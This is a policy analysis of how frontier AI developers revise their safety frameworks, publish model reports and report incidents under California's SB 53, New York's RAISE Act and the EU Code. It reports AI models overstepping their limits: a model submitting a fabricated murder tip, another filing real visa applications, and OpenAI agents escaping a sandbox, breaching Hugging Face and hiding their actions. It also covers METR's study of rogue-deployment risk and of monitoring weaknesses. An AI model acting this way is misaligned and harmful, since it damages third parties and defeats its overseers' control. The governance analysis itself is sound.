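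| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 291 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 2,139 | 71% | 25% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu left them out of the rate because there was nothing to compare the changes with. They contained 88 material changes, and counting those as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71 per cent and the lenient rate to about 43 per cent. The rate also excludes the five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline (a copy with every edit marked), so the sample lacks both the most and the least open revisions.

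Long explanations did not much help outsiders see what had changed. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it has had since 2023, and explained at length why it was giving up its promise to pause development unilaterally. It didn't mention that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The same revision removed the link to computing power from the testing trigger that Stelling and colleagues had scored at 100 per cent. Anthropic announced a new schedule of risk reports every three to six months but did not say that the old trigger had gone.

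Google DeepMind previously defined one of its thresholds as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It changed this to acceleration from "historical rates", while announcing that it had sharpened its definitions. Microsoft promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve. In its changelog, it described the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Microsoft apparently reduced its voluntary commitment because the legal minimum was yearly.

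Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version number. Most of the edits were trivial, but Meta deleted the words "match or" from the scope of its framework, so the framework no longer covered models that only equalled the frontier.

### Which way the changes went

Across all twelve revisions, developers materially changed or removed 306 existing commitments. In 230 of these cases (75 per cent), they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Excluding any one company leaves the share between 67 and 78 per cent, so no single company accounts for the pattern.

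This figure excludes 173 commitments that developers added, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. With additions included, weakenings and removals make up about 48 per cent of material changes, rather than three quarters. The count also gives every change equal weight, so giving up a promise to pause training counts the same as dropping an item from a list of things to monitor.

On the strict reading, developers also left 70 per cent of weakenings unidentified, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. Companies therefore seem about as likely to mention the general area of a change whether it weakens or strengthens a commitment, but less likely to state its direction when it is a weakening. Zhu suggests that the people who write changelogs may simply be keen on the new parts, and does not infer an intention to hide anything.

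The study's main weakness is that no second human coded the data. One of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass, and Claude models also did the repeat runs and second coding that served as checks. Zhu, who held the hypothesis, also wrote the rules and settled the disagreements. Using models from one of the companies under study is also awkward, although the results are not flattering to Anthropic.

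Judging whether a change was announced was the hardest part. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, and their agreement with Zhu on this question was 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, but the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent. The strict rate is therefore much safer to quote, though it also depends on how finely the text is divided. Counting whole sections instead of single commitments lowers it to 49 per cent.

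The strict rate was 60 per cent in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67 per cent in the five after it. Eight revisions are far too few to show that the law made things worse, but there is no sign yet that the duty to justify changes has made those changes easier to see.

### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic published a separate document for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply. Anthropic said the framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risks of sabotage and loss of control, and sets out tiers for each model's capabilities.

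Anthropic goes further than the statute in one respect, by promising a changelog as well as a justification within 30 days of a material update. By July 2026 the changelog listed four versions. The March entry reads, in part, "Revised risk tiers in Section 2.4 across all four systemic risk categories". Anthropic said the new tiers would better fit its evolving threat models and capability assessments. Readers can't tell from this justification whether a model now has to be more or less dangerous to reach a given tier.

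Comparing the versions would settle the matter, but when Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions from the portal that hosts the framework. SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep old versions online, and the withdrawals may be routine. Even so, they leave the public no way to check Anthropic's description of its changes to a legally enforceable document.

### Should developers have to list every change?

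Zhu proposes an "enumeration duty" that would require developers to list each material change to a commitment, and the direction of the change, in a form readers can check against the text. Developers can currently meet both California's requirements and the EU Code's with one sentence about a whole group of commitments.

Such an entry can be short. In the changelog for its 2026 revision, Meta wrote that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Readers can easily see the change, whether or not they like it. Microsoft could have written that it had lengthened the interval between reviews from six months to twelve, that this was a weaker commitment, and that the law now required only a yearly review.

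A duty to list changes to a safety framework would not stop developers from making them. Developers reasonably want room to adapt, because frameworks deal with capabilities that don't exist yet and some thresholds will turn out to be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Stelling and colleagues cite, has also argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. If a test became useless because every model passed it, a developer could drop it immediately, as long as it disclosed the change. Companies already know what they have edited, so listing the changes should take much less work than writing the framework.

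A better objection is that the duty would penalise precision. A developer with 70 specific commitments would have to publish an embarrassing list whenever it loosened them, while one that had promised only "appropriate" measures would have almost nothing to report. SB 53 already gives companies a reason to be vague, and the duty would add another. It therefore needs to come with a minimum standard of precision, and the EU's measurable tiers are the obvious model.

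Zhu's evidence that listing works is also weak. Companies that published more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, but the correlation of −0.58 is based on eight revisions, and it falls to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of material changes. The case for the duty doesn't really depend on these figures, because a complete list leaves no silent changes by definition, but it is hard to know whether a list is complete.

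A redline would help with that, since a computer can produce one that shows every edit. When Zhu traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions, the redline marked all five material changes, while on the strict reading Anthropic's written summaries missed two of them. But a redline gives trivial and important edits the same prominence, and people overlook things in it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* carries a clarification that changes to one early commitment were discussed in a redline linked from Anthropic's version-history page, though Anthropic had not highlighted them on the page itself. Requiring both a list and a redline would let readers check each against the other. Details of security measures would need an exception, which SB 53's redaction rules already provide.

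California would also have to change its 30-day deadline for publishing a revised framework. That gives a developer time to loosen a threshold, release a model that the old threshold would have stopped, and publish the new framework afterwards. The state could require developers to publish a change before releasing any model that relies on it, and to keep every earlier version of the framework online.

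## Reporting on models before release and during internal use

A transparency report covers a single model, unlike a safety framework, which applies to all of a developer's models. California requires a report for new frontier models and for substantially modified versions of existing ones. A system card meets this requirement if it contains the required items.

### What California makes public

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish seven items: its website, a way for people to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. These disclosures can be brief, and none of the items is a measure of how dangerous the model is.

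Large frontier developers must add four summaries. They cover the catastrophic risk assessments that the developer carried out under its framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the developer took to follow the framework. The statute doesn't say how detailed a summary has to be. A company could write something like this:

> We assessed this model for catastrophic risk under our framework, and it reached none of our thresholds. One outside company took part in the testing. We also reviewed our safeguards before release.

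This arguably covers all four, but a reader can't tell which tests the company ran, how close the model came to a threshold, or how long the outside company had with the model. The main legal check on such a report is the ban on materially false or misleading statements, which doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

The report is due no later than the release, so outsiders may get no time to object before the model is out. Giving outside testers access to a model does not count as release, which is sensible, since otherwise a developer would have to publish its report before the testers had produced any results. The treatment of updates is weaker, because each large developer decides for itself which changes require a new report. It could release many small updates, each below its own threshold, and never publish a second report on a model that had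 changed a great deal.

### What the AI Office receives

Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must contain a detailed argument that the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and state the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. For example, a developer might argue that its model can't carry out a cyberattack alone because it loses track of long tasks. Better memory tools would undermine that argument, and the developer would then have to update the report.

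The developer must also supply all evaluation results relevant to the major risks. It must explain how it scored each test, how hard it tried to draw out the model's full abilities, and how the risks compare with and without safeguards. Other required items include the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything), the known limitations of each safety measure, and plans for developing the model over the next six months. If no independent evaluator took part, the developer must justify that.

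One of the most useful requirements is for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A score can be misleading if, say, a broken tool stopped the model from finishing its tasks, and transcripts would show this. Five is a small number, though. If the tool spoiled one run in ten, the chance of seeing at least one spoiled run would be

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41 per cent.

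If a fault spoiled half the runs, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one of five samples showed it. Five samples will therefore usually reveal a test that went badly wrong but often miss an occasional fault. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, unredacted except where national security laws require otherwise. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it immediately sends an interim report containing its argument that the risks are acceptable. The AI Office may not see the test results until three weeks after the public gets the model. For its most capable models, a developer must update the report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the model qualifies as similarly safe to an accepted reference model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's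 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the earliest date the Commission could enforce the rules, by requesting information or ordering recalls.

### Which reader needs which item

The public, a regulator and an outside auditor can do different things with the same information. A sensible division would be:

| Item | Public | Regulator | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
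| Contact details, intended uses, restrictions | In full | In full | In full |
| Conclusion on each risk, and distance from the threshold | In full | In full | In full |
| Test methods and scores | Summary | In full | In full |
| Transcripts of tests on weapons or cyberattacks | None | Random samples | All |
| How the company monitors its models | What the monitoring covers | General design | Working details, with access to the system |
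| New training methods | None | In full | If relevant to the risk |

Transcripts of a model's best answers to weapons questions are hazardous, so they don't belong in a public report. An auditor needs all of them to judge whether the company scored the test fairly, and can read them on the company's computers. A regulator that kept a complete set would become a target for thieves, as the industry associations warned when they opposed SB 53.

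Developers should report new training methods to the regulator. Under the EU Code, they are expected to describe discoveries that change the risks, such as a much more efficient design or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. The AI Office can use this information to judge whether other developers' risk assessments are out of date, whereas an auditor working for one company can do little with it. Publishing it would reveal the method to every competitor.

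The public should get the conclusions in full, because people outside government and the company bear the risk. A conclusion such as "the model reached 80 per cent of our threshold for concern" gives an attacker no practical help.

### Redaction and its abuses

SB 53 lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. But the law doesn't require anyone to approve the redactions in advance, and the full text stays with the developer.

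These grounds for redaction are reasonable but easy to stretch. Almost any embarrassing test result would interest a competitor, and a description of a failed safeguard could help an attacker, so a company can hide bad news and give an honest reason for it. It may not even need to redact, because the statute requires only summaries, and it can leave awkward details out of those without having a redaction to explain.

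Public and private versions of a document can also differ in tone. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that included an estimate of how much AI was speeding up its own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

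Anthropic's public sentence wasn't false, since it matched the company's central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the result was so close to the cutoff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

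Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's published work. As a partial remedy, METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

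Anthropic's reason is believable, since evidence of how a company speeds up AI research would also show others how to do it. The public still has to trust METR about much of this, but readers at least know that they are doing so, which SB 53 does not guarantee. California could improve its rule by protecting every outside reviewer's right to say whether the redacted material supports the published conclusion.

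### Models at work inside the company

A developer's staff often use a model well before the public does. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic described its Mythos Preview model as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development" and said the model made staff four times as productive on average. Staff use such models to write training code, generate training data and help test other models. A faulty or compromised model could distort safety research, put vulnerabilities into the company's software or corrupt its successor's training data. Outsiders can test a released model and complain about it, but they may not know that an internal one exists.

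California's transparency report is due only on release, so it doesn't cover the period before then. During that period, large frontier developers must send internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. Charnock and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act also requires confidential quarterly summaries.

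The Californian duty is limited to assessments that the developer has made, and the statute doesn't specify what a summary must contain. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries to staff who need to know their contents, and they are exempt from public records requests. The office must review reports of critical safety incidents and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but neither provision mentions the internal-use summaries. The statute therefore doesn't oblige anyone to read a summary or act on it, even if the developer reports a serious risk on time.

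Charnock and colleagues propose 15 disclosures for the summaries, in four categories, and discuss the risks of making each kind. They count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. Other researchers have usually counted only models that the developer alone can use. Charnock and colleagues' definition is better, because releasing a model to customers does not make its access to the company's training code any safer.

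| Category | Examples | Main risks of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research; share of internal computing used by these models | Reveals strategy and may push rivals to speed up |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human steering | Reveals working methods and invites criticism |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it | Exposes weaknesses |
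| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access | Discourages companies from examining themselves closely |

For companies unwilling to provide all 15, they pick out four that they think offer the most benefit for the least burden: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how internal models are more capable than public ones, which safety measures are in place, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews and by what method.

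The last question, what percentage of changes experts review, is the hardest to answer with vague reassurance. If a company makes 10,000 changes a month and experts review 95 per cent of them, 500 go through with no expert review. But a company can raise the percentage by having its experts skim, so the figure is of little use without a description of how they review.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. A fixed deadline is easy to enforce, and the requirement to report sooner catches sudden changes, though it depends on the company to notice and admit them. To limit the work, a company whose risks had barely changed could largely reaffirm its previous report. They also prefer a separate periodic report to an extra section in a system card, because companies use models internally for a lot of work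 that isn't tied to any particular release.

In Washington, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a related proposal in October 2026, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out how the government should deal with developers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that the proposal would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, giving the federal government a closer look at the practice. Even a modest duty of this kind would add to the state laws. California receives a company's own assessment of its risk, and facts about how the company uses its models would let officials make an independent one.

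### METR's inspection of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is an example of outside reporting on internal use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used the models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the results.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It divided the question into ability, motive and opportunity.

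METR judged the agents' ability using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of what their agents did at work. When progress was easy to check, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

The evidence on agents' motives came from system cards, incidents that companies reported privately, and cheating in METR's own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

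To assess opportunity, METR examined the companies' monitoring, and one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the monitoring there. Monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and it had weaknesses that a skilled person could exploit. METR thought that current models would find these weaknesses very hard to exploit.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

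A report on a single model at release could not have supported this conclusion, which depends on how a company uses and monitors all of its agents together. METR considers periodic assessments of whole companies much more promising than the usual model-by-model reports, at least for risks from models that pursue their own aims. METR wrote its summary for its donors, which is a reason for some skepticism about its description of the project as the most rigorous of its kind. The four companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could decline next time. The assessment covers February and March 2026, and the months it warned about have now passed.

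### How much companies disclosed before the law

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a wider range of company disclosures. Since 2023, a team led from Stanford has scored major developers on 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company might disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), appeared in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it provides a baseline for measuring the law's effects.

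Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers 13 companies and one flagship model from each. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own transparency reports, and the index team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. One team member took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores.

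The average score was 40 out of 100, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls a significant fall from the year before. Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added indicators, made several others harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time. Two of the newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, received 14 points each. Without them the average would be about 45, because

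(13 × 40 − 2 × 14) / 11 ≈ 44.7.

The low scores are more informative than the trend. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found in a summary with the same title that xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or their efforts to reduce them. It concluded that a company's transparency depended mainly on how much the company valued it, rather than on industry-wide incentives.

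SB 53 gives large frontier developers an incentive to disclose some of this information, since it now requires them to publish something about a new frontier model's catastrophic risks when they release it. But the transparency report doesn't have to cover training data or the environmental effects of building the model, so a company could comply fully and still score badly on the next transparency index.

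### Do the reports help attackers and rivals?

Some disclosures would plainly do harm. If a company published the design of its internal monitoring, a thief, a disgruntled employee or a misaligned model that read the report could look for a way around it. If the company reported a change in its computing use, rivals could infer that a major training run had begun. Charnock and colleagues add that news of one company shifting its computing power to internal AI research might lead others to do the same. Disclosure would then worsen the race that safety rules are meant to slow.

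Companies can reduce these risks by rounding figures, delaying publication or sending the details only to a regulator or an auditor bound by confidentiality. They already publish more than one might expect from the objection. Anthropic disclosed detailed test results for Mythos before releasing it, including results that showed a leap in its cyber capabilities, and OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. But these disclosures were voluntary, and a company will naturally choose to reveal the information least likely to harm it.

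Confidential disclosure can also improve security. When Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety filters, the testers found ways to bypass them, including universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of requests. The companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. Security concerns are therefore a good reason to keep working details out of public reports, but not to withhold them from competent outsiders who can store them safely.

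### Does anyone read them?

Few members of the public will read a long system card. Free Systems' *Model Cards* project has turned the documents into a set of trading cards, comparing developers' safety evidence and pointing out gaps in their reporting. The EU's Model Reports may have hardly any readers outside the AI Office.

A report can be useful even if only a few people read it, provided they know the subject and can ask for more information. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR followed up on the arguments in Anthropic's drafts and obtained further non-public evidence, written and spoken. METR did the same with Anthropic's February 2026 report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring of AI research and details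 of a staff survey. METR (2026) then revised its review and expected Anthropic to change the public report to match.

These cases show that reviewing a report can improve its evidence and wording. They do much less to show that review changes what a company builds or releases, and they all come from one company that invited the scrutiny. The risk of a penalty for misleading statements may make other companies more careful, but only if someone checks the statements against the facts. California's quarterly summaries are a good place to start because the state already collects them. The legislature could require the Office of Emergency Services to have a qualified person read each summary, and give that person the right to demand the assessment behind it.

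## Reporting incidents and near misses

A quarterly summary shows officials how a company's models behave in ordinary use, but incidents have to be reported sooner. If an agent breaks into another company's network, the victim needs to know at once and officials soon afterwards. Other developers need to find out how it happened before their own agents do the same. Safety frameworks don't help much here because they mostly deal with what comes before an incident. In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Zhang and Kodama (2025) found that the frameworks' core structure matches the prevention and monitoring phases of China's four-phase emergency system, but not the response and recovery phases.

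*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) sets out a procedure that covers all the stages. Three US agencies published it: the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) through its centre CAISSI. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

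| Stage | Key practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Build organisational and staff readiness |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence; 6. Limit the damage and stop the agents |
| Recover | 7. Check and reinforce containment before agents start again |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly |

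Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the agencies' recommendations the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test models. The guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that their models had escaped from sandboxes and hacked real organisations and websites. Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred.

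### Three incidents from 2026

On 18 July Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can submit tips about unsolved killings in Philadelphia. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the website contained no description of the perpetrator. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the tip before it reached the police centre that vets tips.

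In another test, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one to May and the other 19 to August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

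The third incident was much more serious. During an OpenAI security evaluation, the company's agents broke out of the test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The Straits Times reported that investigations described a swarm of 700 agents that tried to hide what they had done.

### Detecting an incident

Serious incidents are rare, and the records that might reveal them are very large. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations that it believed involved internet access and found three intrusions into real systems. If each intrusion appeared in a single transcript, about one transcript in 47,000 contained one. A monitor that caught all three but wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless transcripts would also have raised about 141 false alarms.

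The scan also missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while compiling material for METR's investigation of the incidents. They contained a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Nobody had given the monitor these transcripts, so a better monitor would still have missed the intrusion, but a complete register of every test with internet access might have revealed it.

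Companies leave most of this reading to other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies relied almost entirely on AI to monitor and restrain models under test because there was so much data. Johnson says the federal agencies caution against relying on AI alone. People can read the 144 flagged transcripts, though not all 141,000.

Finding incidents the monitor missed is harder. If one transcript in 47,000 contains an intrusion, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 2 per cent chance of including one. A company will learn more by planting transcripts of known incidents among the real ones and counting how many the monitor catches, which is one way to carry out practice 4.

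The agencies also want developers to give outsiders a way to report incidents to them. This would help a company like Hugging Face, which has security staff and would want to know whose agents were in its network. It would not have helped the Philadelphia police, who did not know they had received a false tip.

Slow detection also limits the options for responding. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices.

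### Deciding what counts

Under the key practices, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or the information on it is the target. The Hugging Face breach was both, since OpenAI's agents were the source and Hugging Face's systems were the target. The visa applications were only a control incident, because the model used a public form as any applicant could.

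An action does not count as uninstructed if an attacker directed it. Suppose someone hides a command on a web page, and an agent that reads the page obeys it and emails out confidential files. The agencies would treat this as an instructed action, even though the agent's operator did not want it. The distinction is useful because a company whose agent was attacked has to keep hostile commands away from it, while a company whose agent acted improperly without instruction has to find out why.

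The police tip is a difficult case, but it counts as an incident because the definition includes implicit limits, and no reasonable tester wants a model to invent evidence about a murder. Without the word "implicit", a company that wanted to keep its incident count down could argue that the model did as instructed and broke no rule. Anthropic had told the model to perform tasks on whatever pages it landed on. It had forbidden the model to log in anywhere, open accounts, buy things, give out personal data or submit anything destructive, but by its own account "the instructions did not rule out form submissions." Implicit limits are easier to recognise after someone has crossed them, so the first practice includes telling agents clearly what the task is and what they may not do.

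"Significant" is also vague. The agencies ask each company to draw up its own criteria and severity scores, and leave a common scale for future work. NSA's (2026) press release on the guidance also describes control incidents differently from the joint document, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that disabled its own monitoring and did nothing else would be a control incident under the joint document, but arguably not under the press release. RAND's call for governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control, and on criteria for detecting it, seems well founded.

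A different approach defines incidents by what the developer has claimed. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, explaining why it is safe enough. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case. If a developer had claimed that its agents could not leave a sandbox, even one harmless escape would count. This definition covers near misses without needing a list of harms, but it gives companies an incentive to claim as little as possible.

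### Keeping the evidence

Once a company suspects an incident, it has to stop the agent without destroying the record of what the agent did. These aims can conflict. The first key practice recommends single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning computers the company sets up for one test and then discards, so that an agent can't leave anything behind for later agents to find. If the logs are on the same computers, the company discards them too, so it needs to copy them elsewhere while the test is running.

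The copy must also be out of the agent's reach. Accident investigations don't usually require this, because faulty equipment can't alter its own records. The agents that breached Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done. According to Hoefer, the agencies want developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and to reconstruct what the agents did.

For each run, useful evidence would include the model version, its instructions, the tools and credentials it had, its full transcript and the network traffic. The instructions matter as much as the transcript because, without them, nobody could have known that the police-tip test had left form submissions open. SB 53 doesn't specify what logs developers must keep after an incident.

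### Triggers and deadlines

California's list of critical safety incidents has four entries:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

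Only the last can cover an event that has not yet harmed anyone, so it is the closest California comes to requiring reports of near misses. New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's approach but gives developers a fifth of the time to report. The EU Code sets deadlines by the type of harm, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Regime | What triggers a report | Deadline |
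|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | One of the four listed events | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | 5 days |
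| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The EU gives a company longer to report a death than a cyberattack, possibly because an attack may still be spreading, while it can take time to establish whether a model contributed to someone's death. A signatory must also send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. California does not require such a structured series of reports.

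The White House added a fourth demand on 9 October 2026. The Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force under Jay Clayton, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to remedy any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) links the demand to the incidents on government systems that Anthropic had reported. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), a State Department spokesman said the visa applications had prompted this first action by the task force. The task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. Because Congress has passed no counterpart to the state laws, it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the demand.

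The Hugging Face breach shows how much incident reporting depends on the threshold that triggers it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, but California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold.

| Rule or proposal | Would the breach count? | What would follow |
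|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, according to state officials | No duty to report |
| RAISE Act | Probably not, given its similar definition | Nothing; the Act takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU Code | Yes, most naturally as a serious cybersecurity breach | First report within 5 days |
| Federal key practices | Yes, as a control incident and a cybersecurity incident | Voluntary notice to government and to Hugging Face |
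| White House demand | Yes, but it came after the breach | Immediate disclosure |
| National security case | If the breach weakened a claim about the model | Notice within 24 hours |
| GovAI's proposals | Yes | Mandatory report, and an independent investigation if serious enough |

The officials' answer is consistent with the text of California's law. The two entries on weights and loss of control require death or bodily injury, and a breach of one company's systems falls far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. The entry on deception comes closest to applying, because the agents tried to hide what they had done, but the state would have to show that they did this to deceive OpenAI, rather than Hugging Face, and that it demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

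Hundreds of agents left a leading developer's test environment and broke into another company, and the state with the first frontier AI statute had no right to a report. That is a poor result for a law meant to generate evidence. Legislators counted loss of control only when it kills or injures someone, which excluded the kind of event that became common within a year.

### Separating the delays

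The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The dates they gave show where the time went.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Model submits the tip | 18 July | – |
| Anthropic discovers it | 28 September | 72 |
| Anthropic tells the police | 7 October | 9 |
| Anthropic publishes its report | 9 October | 2 |

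Detection took 72 of the 81 days before the police found out. Legal reporting deadlines would have affected only the other nine. If the tip had counted as a critical safety incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 1 October and California's 15-day deadline on 13 October. Even a report on the day of discovery would have reached the police more than ten weeks late.

A deadline that starts at discovery can also give a company a reason not to look for incidents. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring developers to review the logs of any test with live internet access within, say, 14 days. Such a rule might have prevented most of the 20 visa applications. The model filed the first in May and the other 19 in August, so finding and fixing the fault by the end of June would have prevented the later ones.

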